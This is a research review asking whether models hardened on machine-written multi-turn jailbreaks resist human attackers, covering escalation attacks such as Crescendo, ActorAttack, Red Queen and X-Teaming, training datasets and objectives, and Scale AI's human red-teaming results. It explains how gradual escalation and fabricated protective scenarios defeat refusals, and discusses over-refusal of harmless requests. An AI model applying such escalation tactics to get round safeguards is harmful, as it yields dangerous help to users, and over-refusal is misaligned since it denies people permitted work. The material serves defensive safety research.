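# Do defenses trained on synthetic escalation attacks hold against human multi-turn attackers?

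## What is being asked, and how it can be tested

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers train these models further to answer questions helpfully and to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks fit in one message, while others take several turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. These multi-turn attacks have proved hard to stop. In *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Constantin (July 2026) reported that Cisco's researchers had got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns.

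One defense is to train models on examples of such conversations. Human attackers are slow and expensive, so other language models write most of the examples. That leaves open whether a model that has learned to resist machine-written attacks will also resist human attackers.

### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of prompts and good replies, and train the model to make each good reply more probable given its prompt. To teach refusal, they include pairs in which the prompt is harmful and the reply is a refusal. A small share of such pairs can be enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely after training on pairs of which about 5% were refusals. A second stage, reinforcement learning, scores replies that the model writes itself and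 makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

What the model learns from this is less certain than the percentages suggest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off a firework material. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the neutrally worded prompt but refused the one that sounded more like a plan. It had been trained to refuse based on the intent visible in the prompt, so a user who hid that intent could get the information. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the reward on the reply itself. Each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, so an unsafe reply (*s* = 0) gets no reward however helpful it is.

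Training can also cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace this to innocent wording in the harmful training examples, which the model learns to treat as a warning sign. Over-refusal matters for every result on defenses, because a model could resist all jailbreaks by refusing every request. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training refusal on three small open models and found that none avoided fragile refusal while also preserving general ability and keeping the behavior easy to correct.

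### Why a conversation gives an attacker more room

A chat model reads the whole conversation before each reply. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes the reply at turn *t* as *r_t* = M(*q_t* | *H_{t−1}*), where *q_t* is the new message and *H_{t−1}* is everything both sides wrote before it. An attacker can therefore influence the reply through earlier turns as well as through the new message.

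Suppose a publisher trains a chatbot never to reveal the murderer in a forthcoming detective novel. The chatbot refuses a user who asks outright. A more patient user asks about the country house where the story is set, then about the guests, then about where each guest was on the night of the murder, and finally which of those alibis is flawed. None of these messages asks for the murderer's name, and the last one makes sense only together with the chatbot's earlier replies, which already contain most of the answer. This is gradual escalation, a multi-turn attack that starts with harmless requests and moves step by step toward a harmful one.

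In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues studied what happens inside a model during Crescendo, a gradual-escalation attack. They used Meta's Llama 3 8B and a hardened version of it, which had extra training to resist attacks. They trained small classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether a reply was harmful, with over 99% accuracy on single-turn examples. Then they kept the final, harmful reply of a successful attack fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns the model saw. The more turns it saw, the less of the reply the classifiers generally marked as harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for why multi-turn jailbreaks work, but their detailed analysis covers only five conversations. Pasting the whole conversation into one message gave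 nearly the same result, so the accumulated context seems to matter more than the division into turns.

An attacker also learns from each reply what the model will allow. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took successful automated attacks, deleted the earliest user messages and sent the rest to the same model in a new conversation. On average, about half of the messages were enough to get as far as the original attack. The attacker may still have needed the deleted messages to find the ones that worked.

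Persistence itself reduces the share of safe replies. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models against a synthetic attacker, a language model playing the hostile user. Safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first turn to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the fifty-first. The experiment used two harmful prompts and one automatic safety classifier, with no human check, so the decline is more reliable than the exact rates. Part of the decline may have little to do with safety. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) found that models did on average 39% worse on ordinary tasks when the instructions arrived over several turns.

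Conversation history can also help the defender. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), automated attacks succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall, but in only 6.64% of those where the model's first reply was a refusal. The refusal stays in the context, and later replies tend to be consistent with it. An attack that starts gradually avoids triggering that early refusal.

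### The question, stated precisely

After a model is hardened on conversations from a synthetic attacker, attacks by that attacker will almost certainly succeed less often than before. The question is how much of that drop remains when the attackers are human.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, identify the premise behind this kind of defense, which is that training on a varied set of attacks will generalize to attacks the model has not seen. One way the premise could fail for human attackers is that their conversations follow a different distribution from synthetic ones, with different openings, tactics and pacing. In *ADVERSA* (2026), for example, a synthetic attacker trained only on single-turn examples drifted over long conversations toward the polite, cooperative tone of the model it was attacking, and sometimes refused to continue the attack. A model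 trained against such an attacker gets little practice with users who persist.

The other difficulty is that the distribution of human attacks is not fixed. Human attackers are adaptive, choosing the next message after seeing how the target replied. Hardening a model changes its replies and therefore what people try. A model may block every tactic in its training data and still fail against the tactic people switch to.

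### Counting successes

To compare defenses, researchers need a common list of harmful requests. The usual one is *HarmBench*, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compiled partly from AI companies' usage policies. It has 510 entries, 400 of them text only, in seven subject areas that include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. Each entry is a goal for the attacker, and the attack method supplies the messages, so the same list can be used for single messages and long conversations. Many multi-turn studies use a subset of 159 entries.

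A judge, which can be a person or a model, also has to decide whether each reply is harmful. HarmBench comes with a judge model trained to approximate human decisions, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that it agrees with people about as often as GPT-4 does. Other judges are much cruder, such as a keyword check that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language. The keyword check gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a model judge following a written rubric gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

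Even a fairly good judge can distort a comparison. If an attack succeeds with probability *s*, and the judge catches a share *t* of the successful attacks but also flags a share *f* of the failed ones, the expected measured rate is *ts* + *f*(1 − *s*). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through a case where two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of replies from each. The judge's errors are mostly false alarms for one system and mostly misses for the other, so the first appears to fail 60% of the time and the second 46%. A hardened model often phrases its replies differently from the original, so a before-and-after comparison is open to the same error.

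Papers differ in how they calculate the attack success rate. It can be the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose an attacker makes 10 attempts on each of 100 requests, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts work. The rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per request is 50% if the successes fall on 50 different requests, but only 5% if they all fall on the same five. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published attack success rates are usually per request, despite the name, and that many papers leave the calculation unclear.

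### Repeated attempts

When every attempt on a request has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 5% and *k* = 20, this comes to about 64%. A defense that holds 19 times out of 20 would therefore fail more often than not against someone who spends an afternoon making 20 attempts. Success rates after one attempt and after twenty also measure different things.

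Real attempts don't meet the formula's conditions, partly because requests differ in difficulty. If half of them have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half can't be obtained at all, the average is still 5%, but only 44% of requests succeed within 20 attempts, instead of 64%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. In its model, the share of requests still holding out after *N* attempts shrinks like *N*^(−*a*), where *a* depends on how many requests are nearly impossible. This is far slower than the simple formula's exponential decline. It also means that one attack method can overtake another as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method that did worse than its rival with a single attempt was ahead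 by the fifteenth.

In a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, attackers' success rate also rose more slowly with repeated attempts than it would have if the attempts were independent. The test covered prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are placed in text that a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

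Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who has failed once may do better on the next attempt. Wei and colleagues gave failed automated attacks five more turns. Continuing from the end of the failed conversation raised one method's success rate by 8.8 percentage points on average. Returning to the most promising point in the conversation, and keeping only the messages needed to reach it, raised the rate by 17.4 points. People do this without being told to, and they apply what they learn from one request to the next. The figure for a human attacker could therefore be higher or lower than 64%.

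Any reported result has to include the number of attempts and the judge used. Zhang and colleagues reran published multi-turn attacks under common rules. One attack's success rate per request against GPT-5 fell from 56.6% to 31.8% when they cut the maximum number of exchanges with the target from 50 to 10. Another attack's success rate fell from 71.1% to 12.0% when three judges had to agree.

### The tests that bear on the question

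Five kinds of test bear on whether synthetic training protects against people.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Live humans attack a hardened model | Whether people who see its replies and adjust can break it | How people with more time or skill would do |
| Replayed human conversations | Whether the model resists messages that people really wrote | What those people would have written after seeing the new model's replies |
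| Held-out attackers (methods absent from the training data) | Whether the training carries over to another automated method | Whether it carries over to people |
| Humans and machines on the same targets | How well machine success rates predict human ones | Whether synthetic training caused the resistance |
| Deployed systems | How a whole product holds up against motivated people | How much the model's training contributed, as opposed to filters and monitoring around it |

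Live tests come closest to answering the question, provided the tested model was trained on synthetic escalation attacks. They are expensive, so few exist. The best known is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a Scale AI study by Li, Han and colleagues (2024), which also warns against using the success rates of automated attacks as a substitute for those of human attacks.

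Replayed tests are cheap and repeatable, but the attacker can't react to the new model's replies. If the fourth recorded message refers to something only the original model wrote, the attack may fail for that reason alone. Nasr and colleagues object more generally to fixed sets of old attacks. They tested twelve published defenses with attacks adapted to each one, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The majority of the twelve had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

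Testing a defense against attackers held out of its training gives a partial answer with moderate effort. How informative the test is depends on how much the new attack method differs from those used in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, tested a hardened Llama model whose developers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks it had not seen in training. Automated Crescendo attacks, which take multiple turns, succeeded in 54.2% of attempts. The two figures come from different set-ups, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain. The model's extra training used single-turn examples, so the result shows how well that training carried over to multi-turn attacks, but not how well multi-turn training would have worked.

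Evidence from deployed systems involves the most realistic attackers, but researchers have the least control over the conditions. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security group Talos read real attackers' prompt logs and found them dividing a task across separate sessions, which a defense that checks one conversation at a time would miss. Researchers can learn attackers' tactics from such logs, but they can't calculate a success rate from them.

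To find out whether the synthetic conversations themselves change how well a model resists attacks, researchers have to train several copies of it on different data and have the same attackers try each one. If the attackers are human, researchers have to pay them to attack every copy.

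## How models are trained on synthetic escalation attacks

Developers usually choose harmful requests, have a synthetic attacker pursue each one in conversation with a target model, and use a judge to find where the target complied. They then replace the harmful reply with a safe one, mix in ordinary dialogue, and fine-tune a model on the result. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this method to build SafeMTData, a small public dataset that later studies have reused.

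### From a harmful request to a training conversation

Ren and colleagues took 600 harmful requests from the training data of an earlier defense, after filtering out overlaps with HarmBench, the list they used for testing. Without that filter, a model might refuse the test requests because it had been trained on the same topics. The open model WizardLM-2-8x22B was the attacker, and a chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was the target. They aimed for three successful conversations per request. The paper's main text reports a total of 1,680 conversations, while its appendix mentions 1,000 successful ones. Later work uses the larger figure.

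The judge scores replies from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (everything the attacker wanted), and only a 5 counts as a successful attack. For the training data, the judge also has to find the first harmful reply in each conversation, because the refusal goes there. If it misses a harmful reply, that reply can stay in the training data as an example for the model to imitate. *Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested four existing judges on 100 human-labeled replies. The judges missed between 39% and 100% of the harmful ones, apparently because many carried a warning that the content was fictional. Llama 3 70B, using a new prompt written for this task, missed only 6%.

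DeepSeek's model also wrote the refusals for SafeMTData. Ren and colleagues then added two ordinary examples from UltraChat, a public collection of harmless dialogues, for every safety example. A model trained only on attack conversations could learn that long conversations end in refusal. The ordinary dialogue also helps preserve general ability, but Llama 3 8B's score on a coding test still fell from 58.5% to 52.4% after the training.

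They fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs far fewer computing resources than adjusting the whole model. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix *W* unchanged and learns a correction *BA*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide, so together they contain far fewer adjustable numbers than *W*. The number of columns in *B* is the rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated corrections.

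### The attackers that supply the conversations

Most of what a hardened model learns about attacks comes from the second step, so it matters how the synthetic attacker works. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), Russinovich, Salem and Eldan automated Crescendo, the gradual-escalation attack, using GPT-4 as the attacker. GPT-4 is given instructions that describe the attack and examples of successful conversations. It takes the target's latest replies into account when writing each message, but its instructions and examples stay the same.

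Those fixed examples may make the attacks resemble one another. Ren and colleagues ran Crescendo three times on each request and measured how much the messages differed between runs. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the average similarity of these lists from 1 to get a diversity score. Crescendo scored between 0.22 and 0.25, depending on the target, while their own attack, ActorAttack, scored between 0.32 and 0.36.

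ActorAttack (later renamed ActorBreaker) varies its attacks by starting from different "actors", the paper's term for people and things connected with the harmful request. The attacker model lists actors of six types, according to whether they create, carry out, distribute, receive, facilitate or regulate the harmful thing. For the chatbot that must not reveal the murderer in a detective novel, the actors might include the author, a bookseller and a reviewer with an advance copy. The attacker model picks one, plans a path from that actor to the forbidden answer, and writes the messages along the path. Using more types of actor exposes more weaknesses. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 44% of the time when they started only from creators, and 80% of the time when all six types were available.

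The conversations always move from a related subject to the harmful request, with a limit of five messages in the paper's tests. ActorAttack also adapts less than Crescendo. The attacker model first writes the whole conversation, predicting the target's replies. An optional step then adjusts the messages when the real target refuses or doesn't recognize the actor. Across five models, the attack succeeded 72.7% of the time on average without this step and 81.2% with it. A conversation in SafeMTData can therefore be a successful attack even if its user messages barely respond to the target's replies.

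Red Queen is even more rigid. Jiang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write 40 scenarios in which the user claims to be protecting others from someone else's harmful plan. The scenarios vary the user's occupation or relationship to the supposed wrongdoer, and the multi-turn versions have three, four or five turns. The researchers also compiled 1,400 harmful actions, 100 from each of 14 categories, and inserted every action into every scenario to get 56,000 attacks. All of the attacks therefore use the same kind of deception. They also can't adapt to the target, because each scenario is written in full before the target sees it.

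X-Teaming, which Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, built to imitate the variety of human red-teamers, divides the work among four components:

- The planner, GPT-4o, writes several plans for each request. A plan gives the user a persona, a context and an approach, and sets out steps from a neutral topic to the harmful one.
- The attacker, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, follows a plan and writes each message in light of the conversation so far.
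- The verifier, again GPT-4o, scores every reply from 1 to 5.
- The prompt optimizer steps in when the score falls. It uses the verifier's explanation to criticize the last message and rewrite it, up to four times.

If a plan in X-Teaming runs out before the attack succeeds, the planner extends it. X-Teaming therefore varies both the plan and the individual messages, and it reacts to the real target throughout. The models behind its components and the seven-turn limit stay fixed. Attackers can also improve during training. In *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker and target take turns improving through self-play.

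Synthetic attacks can cover many topics but use few tactics. For *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) had GPT-5 fill in two five-message templates to produce 1,500 attack scenarios, which they used to test models. By their count, the scenarios cover 1,175 distinct topics, and 98.4% of the scenarios are unique. Yet all 1,000 scenarios about illegal activities use the same five kinds of message in the same order. A model trained on them could learn to recognize that order and still be vulnerable to attacks that seek the same information in any other way.

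### The datasets

Three datasets recur in research on multi-turn defenses.

| Dataset | Harmful requests | Source of the user's messages | Size | Original training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMTData | 600 | ActorAttack, run by WizardLM-2-8x22B | 1,680 conversations | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Red-Queen-Guard data | From a list of 1,400 actions | Red Queen scenarios, written by Llama 3.1 70B | 11,200 preference pairs | Direct preference optimization |
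| XGuard-Train | 10,000 | X-Teaming, run by Qwen 2.5 32B | 30,695 conversations | Supervised fine-tuning |

Jiang and colleagues trained Red-Queen-Guard to defend against their own attack. Its training data consists of preference pairs, each with a conversation, a safe reply to prefer and a harmful reply to avoid. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), which compares its own defense with Red-Queen-Guard, reports that Llama 3.1 405B wrote the safe replies.

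XGuard-Train has about 18 times as many conversations as SafeMTData. Rahman and colleagues sampled the dataset's 10,000 harmful behaviors from an existing collection, in proportion to the size of each of the collection's 13 risk categories. The planner wrote two to five plans for each behavior, and the attacker tried them on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Where an attack succeeded, they instructed a model to write a new final reply that explained why the last message was unsafe, withheld the harmful information, and fit the tone of the conversation.

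Rahman and colleagues used about 14,000 of these conversations to fine-tune two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They made three passes through the data, using LoRA with rank 8 and a learning rate of 0.0001. For comparison, they trained other copies with the same settings on SafeMTData or on ordinary data alone. The ordinary data came from Tulu-Mix, a public collection. They give the ratio of Tulu-Mix to safety data as 1:2, which would mean twice as much safety data as ordinary data. But they also say they followed an established procedure, and Ren and colleagues, who cite the same procedure, used the opposite ratio. The difference could affect how often the model refuses harmless requests.

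### From one conversation to several training items

A training item pairs text for the model to read with a reply for it to learn. A conversation with *T* turns contains *T* replies, so it can supply *T* items. Miah and colleagues divide conversations this way to train TRACE, in which the model assesses the conversation so far before it answers.

Take the four-turn conversation about the detective novel, and suppose the chatbot's last reply gave away the murderer. The judge marks only that reply as harmful, so a refusal takes its place. With *T* = 4, the conversation supplies these items:

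| Item | What the model reads | Reply it learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question about the house | The original description |
| 2 | Turn 1 and the question about the guests | The original list |
| 3 | Turns 1–2 and the question about where everyone was | The original account |
| 4 | Turns 1–3 and the question about the alibis | A refusal |

Let *u_t* be the user's message at turn *t* and *a_t* the target reply. The model reads τ_*t* = (*u_1*, *a_1*, …, *u_t*) and learns to produce *a_t*. The first three of the four items teach the model to keep answering, and the fourth teaches it to refuse. This should reduce over-refusal, because the model learns to answer questions about a country house even in a conversation that later turns into an attack. A developer who trains only on the last reply of each conversation gets one item, the refusal, instead of all four.

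The position of the refusal also affects which replies the model learns to give. The third reply already contains most of the information needed to identify the murderer. If the judge marked that reply as the first harmful one, the refusal would move to turn 3 and the model would learn to refuse earlier. X-Teaming's verifier gives a 4 to replies that contain clearly prohibited material but fall short of the full request. Since only a 5 counts as success, such a reply can remain in the conversation before the refusal. If the developer trains on every turn, the model learns to give that reply too.

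### The two training objectives

For one item, the quantity that supervised fine-tuning reduces, called the loss, is

*L*_SFT = −log π_θ(*y* | *x*).

Here *x* is the conversation the model reads, including the newest user message, and *y* is the reply it should learn. θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, and π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model with those weights produces *y* after reading *x*. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual pieces of text in *y*, each calculated from everything before it. The logarithm is the natural one, so a refusal with a probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6, and one with a probability of 50% gives about 0.7. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over all the items. For the conversation about the novel, *x* is τ_*t*, *y* is *a_t*, and the four losses add up to

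−log π_θ(*a_1* | τ_1) − log π_θ(*a_2* | τ_2) − log π_θ(*a_3* | τ_3) − log π_θ(*a_4* | τ_4).

Supervised fine-tuning never shows the model the harmful reply that the refusal replaced. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both, and trains the model to favor one over the other. Its loss for one preference pair is

*L*_DPO = −log σ( β [ log( π_θ(*y⁺* | *x*) / π_ref(*y⁺* | *x*) ) − log( π_θ(*y⁻* | *x*) / π_ref(*y⁻* | *x*) ) ] ).

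The safe reply is *y⁺* and the harmful one is *y⁻*. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, so each fraction measures how much more or less probable a reply has become. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β, a positive number, and a larger β generally keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the refusal ten times as probable and the harmful reply a tenth as probable, then with β = 0.1 the expression inside σ is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46, and the loss falls to about 0.49. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two fractions, so it can fall even when the refusal becomes less probable, as long as the harmful reply's probability falls by a larger factor.

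SafeMTData contains only safe replies, so it suits supervised fine-tuning. To try DPO on the same conversations, *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a harmful reply alongside each refusal. Its versions of the data let researchers compare training methods on the same synthetic attacks.

### What the data leaves out

Both losses are averages over recorded conversations, so they don't directly train the model to behave well in other kinds of conversations. Any resistance to human attackers has to come from generalization, and how developers produce the data limits what the model can generalize from.

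One such limit is length. Conversations in SafeMTData and XGuard-Train average about five turns, and Red Queen's multi-turn scenarios stop at five, so models trained on this data get no examples of the twentieth turn of an attack. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, the share of safe replies was still falling long after the fifth turn.

The model also sees few examples of a user who stays in the same conversation and argues after a refusal. When developers replace the harmful reply with a refusal, the conversation normally ends there, with no next message from a frustrated user. ActorAttack also removes some earlier refusals. If the target refuses a message, the program deletes that message from the conversation and tries a milder one, so the finished conversation looks cooperative throughout. In many chat products, human attackers can also edit a refused message or start again.

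The attacker's writing style is also constant, because one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote the user's side of all 30,695 conversations in XGuard-Train. Anything that model rarely writes is rare in the data, however many personas the planner generates. Miah and colleagues used five attack methods and two attacker models, which widens the range, but both attackers are still language models.

Attackers adapt to their target's replies, so the choice of target model affects the data. SafeMTData records attacks that worked against one DeepSeek model, and XGuard-Train records attacks that worked against three models. None of these models had received the safety training the data was meant for, so the data doesn't show how an attacker would respond to a hardened model's replies. Developers can collect new conversations by attacking the hardened model, then train it again.

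Rahman and colleagues try to bring in human variety by instructing the planner to think like a skilled human red-teamer. Its plans score 0.70 for diversity, against 0.28 for ActorAttack's. But the variety comes from GPT-4o's imitation of a red-teamer. The score measures how much the plans differ from one another, so it could be just as high if none of them resembled anything a person would do.

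## Live human attackers against hardened models

In August 2024, Li and colleagues reported on a test in which professional attackers, or red-teamers, tried to get harmful answers from four hardened models using ordinary chat. The red-teamers worked with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing to AI developers. Three of the four models had withstood automated attacks on at least 90% of harmful requests. The red-teamers got harmful answers to between 52% and 88% of the requests.

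*AMT-X* (2026), which introduces a newer automated attack, still cites this result for the claim that human multi-turn attackers defeat defenses with single-digit failure rates. The numbers are outdated, because all four defenses used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. FAR.AI, a research organization, reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that two much stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack it ran.

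### The four defenses

Representation rerouting (RR) changes the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Its developers ran harmful prompts and replies through two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training. If *R* is the frozen copy's activity on a harmful example and *R*′ is the other copy's, the loss is

*L*_RR = max(0, cos(*R*, *R*′)).

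The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The copies start out identical, so the loss starts at 1. It reaches 0 once the trained copy's activity is at right angles to the original's. The model then can't easily continue the harmful reply and often produces gibberish. A second loss keeps the model's activity on harmless examples close to the original's. RR is the hardened Llama that Bullwinkel and colleagues later attacked with Crescendo.

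Latent adversarial training (LAT) also works on the model's internal activity. During training, an algorithm alters that activity to make a harmful reply more likely, and the model learns to refuse anyway.

DERTA adds training examples in which the refusal comes partway through a harmful reply. Ordinary refusal examples put the refusal at the start, so they give a model little training in stopping once it has begun a harmful reply.

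The last defense, CYGNET, is a closed model from the security company Gray Swan AI, built on the same idea as RR. It also has a harmful-content detector, which ends the conversation when triggered on Gray Swan's website.

Li and colleagues excluded defenses optimized against a particular attack, because such defenses might resist that attack and little else. The rule was reasonable for their purpose, but it excludes models trained on a synthetic attacker's conversations. Even without the rule, they could not have tested models trained on the three datasets that later studies use, because none had been released yet.

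### How the red-teamers worked

The requests were 240 entries from HarmBench, excluding the copyright questions. They covered misinformation (54 requests), illegal activities (53), cybercrime (52), chemical and biological weapons (42), harassment (21) and other harms (18).

Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees, and a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university. At least six red-teamers tested each defense, though not always the same people.

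They saw only the model's replies and couldn't edit them or write the beginning of one. They could send as many messages as they liked and choose between three temperatures. Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a reply. For each request, the procedure was as follows:

1. One red-teamer had up to 30 minutes, then rated the attempt as failed, partially successful or fully successful.
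2. After a partial success, a second red-teamer started from scratch without seeing the first one's work.
3. A reviewer checked each full success against HarmBench's criteria. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer started from scratch, and a second reviewer checked any success.
4. GPT-4o judged the conversations that the reviewers had approved, and the researchers discarded the ones it rejected.

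Up to three red-teamers could work on a request, for a total of up to 90 minutes. But the second joined only if the first had partially succeeded, so a request got at most 30 minutes if the first red-teamer failed completely.

For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-message attacks against RR, LAT and DERTA, using HarmBench's default settings. Four use only the model's replies, while the other two also use its weights, which ordinary users of a closed chatbot can't see. A request counts as a success in the combined automated rate if any of the six attacks worked on it.

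### What they found

All the success rates below are shares of the 240 requests.

| Defense | Red-teamers | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack | Average time for a successful human attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (from another paper) | 0% (from another paper) | 16.5 minutes |

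Li and colleagues took the zero success rates for automated attacks on CYGNET from its developers' paper rather than running the attacks themselves. That paper used the same HarmBench requests, but it covered only three of the six attacks, along with some others, and may have used different background instructions. Li and colleagues warn against comparing those zeros directly with the human success rate.

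The paper's abstract summarizes the result as human success rates above 70% against defenses with reported single-digit rates. This fits LAT best among the defenses that Scale tested with both human and automated attacks. People's success rate against LAT was 65 percentage points higher than that of the automated attacks combined. The summary fits RR and DERTA less well. People got past RR on only about half the requests, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. The least effective one broke it on 16% of requests, and the six together broke it on two thirds.

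CYGNET looked safer than RR in automated tests, but human attackers broke it on 70.4% of requests, compared with 51.7% for RR. With 240 requests, each rate has a margin of error of about six points, so the 19-point difference is probably real.

Besides the borrowed zeros, there are two other reasons to be cautious about this reversal. The red-teamers' comments suggest they attacked RR before CYGNET, so they may have been better at attacking by the time they reached CYGNET. RR's lead may also be partly due to over-refusal. Some red-teamers complained that harmless questions could trigger its gibberish, which then ruined the rest of the conversation.

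The attack success rate against CYGNET also depends on whether successes after an alarm count. Scale used the model's API, where the detector raised an alarm but didn't end the conversation. The red-teamers succeeded on 169 requests before any alarm and on another 17 by continuing after one. Counting both gives a success rate of 77.5%. Li and colleagues report the lower rate, which counts only the 169, because the website would have ended the other 17 conversations.

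Average attack times are a poor guide to a defense's strength. Successful attacks on LAT took longer on average than those on RR, although red-teamers broke LAT far more often. The averages also leave out every request on which the red-teamers failed.

In a separate experiment, the red-teamers attacked a version of Llama 3 8B that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. They spent 240 hours in total on 43 biosecurity questions, with no time limit on any one question, and people graded the answers. Li and colleagues report that the red-teamers succeeded on 51.2% of the questions (22 of 43), the six automated attacks combined on 25.6%, and the best single attack on 11.6%. These rates aren't comparable with the HarmBench ones because the red-teamers had more time and the grading was different. The sample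 is also small.

### Why people did better

Comparing attacks is hard even when they are all automated. When Zhang and colleagues gave five multi-turn attacks the same limits and judges, their ranking changed. In the Scale study, the human and automated attackers differed in at least six other ways.

| What differed | Automated attacks | Red-teamers | Whom it favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | One | As many as they liked | Red-teamers |
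| Tries at each request | Six methods | One person, sometimes two or three | Unclear |
| Limit on each try | Number of steps or amount of computing | 30 minutes | Unclear |
| Temperature | Not varied | A choice of 0, 0.5 or 1 | Red-teamers |
| Access to the model | Two of the six used its weights | Chat only | Automated attacks |
| Judging | GPT-4o, then one person | The attacker, a reviewer, then GPT-4o | Automated attacks |

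The number of turns probably matters most. About 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations had more than one turn. That doesn't prove the extra turns were necessary, because nobody asked the red-teamers to use only one. Li and colleagues recognized Crescendo as the automated attack closest to their red-teamers' approach, but its code wasn't available when they ran their tests.

Bullwinkel and colleagues later partly filled that gap by running automated Crescendo attacks on RR itself. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful requests, with up to ten turns per attempt and up to ten chances to go back and try a different message. Together, the two studies cover three of the four combinations of attacker and number of turns.

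| Attacker on RR | One turn | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 8.3% of 240 requests (six attacks combined) | 54.2% of attempts (Crescendo, ten requests) |
| Human | Not tested separately | 51.7% of 240 requests |

Given several turns, a program did about as well as the professionals. The comparison is rough because one rate is per attempt and the other per request, the requests were different, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their automatic scorer didn't always agree with their own idea of a successful jailbreak. But the increase from 8.3% to 54.2% is large, and no human was involved in it. Much of the human attackers' apparent advantage in the Scale study may therefore come from having several turns.

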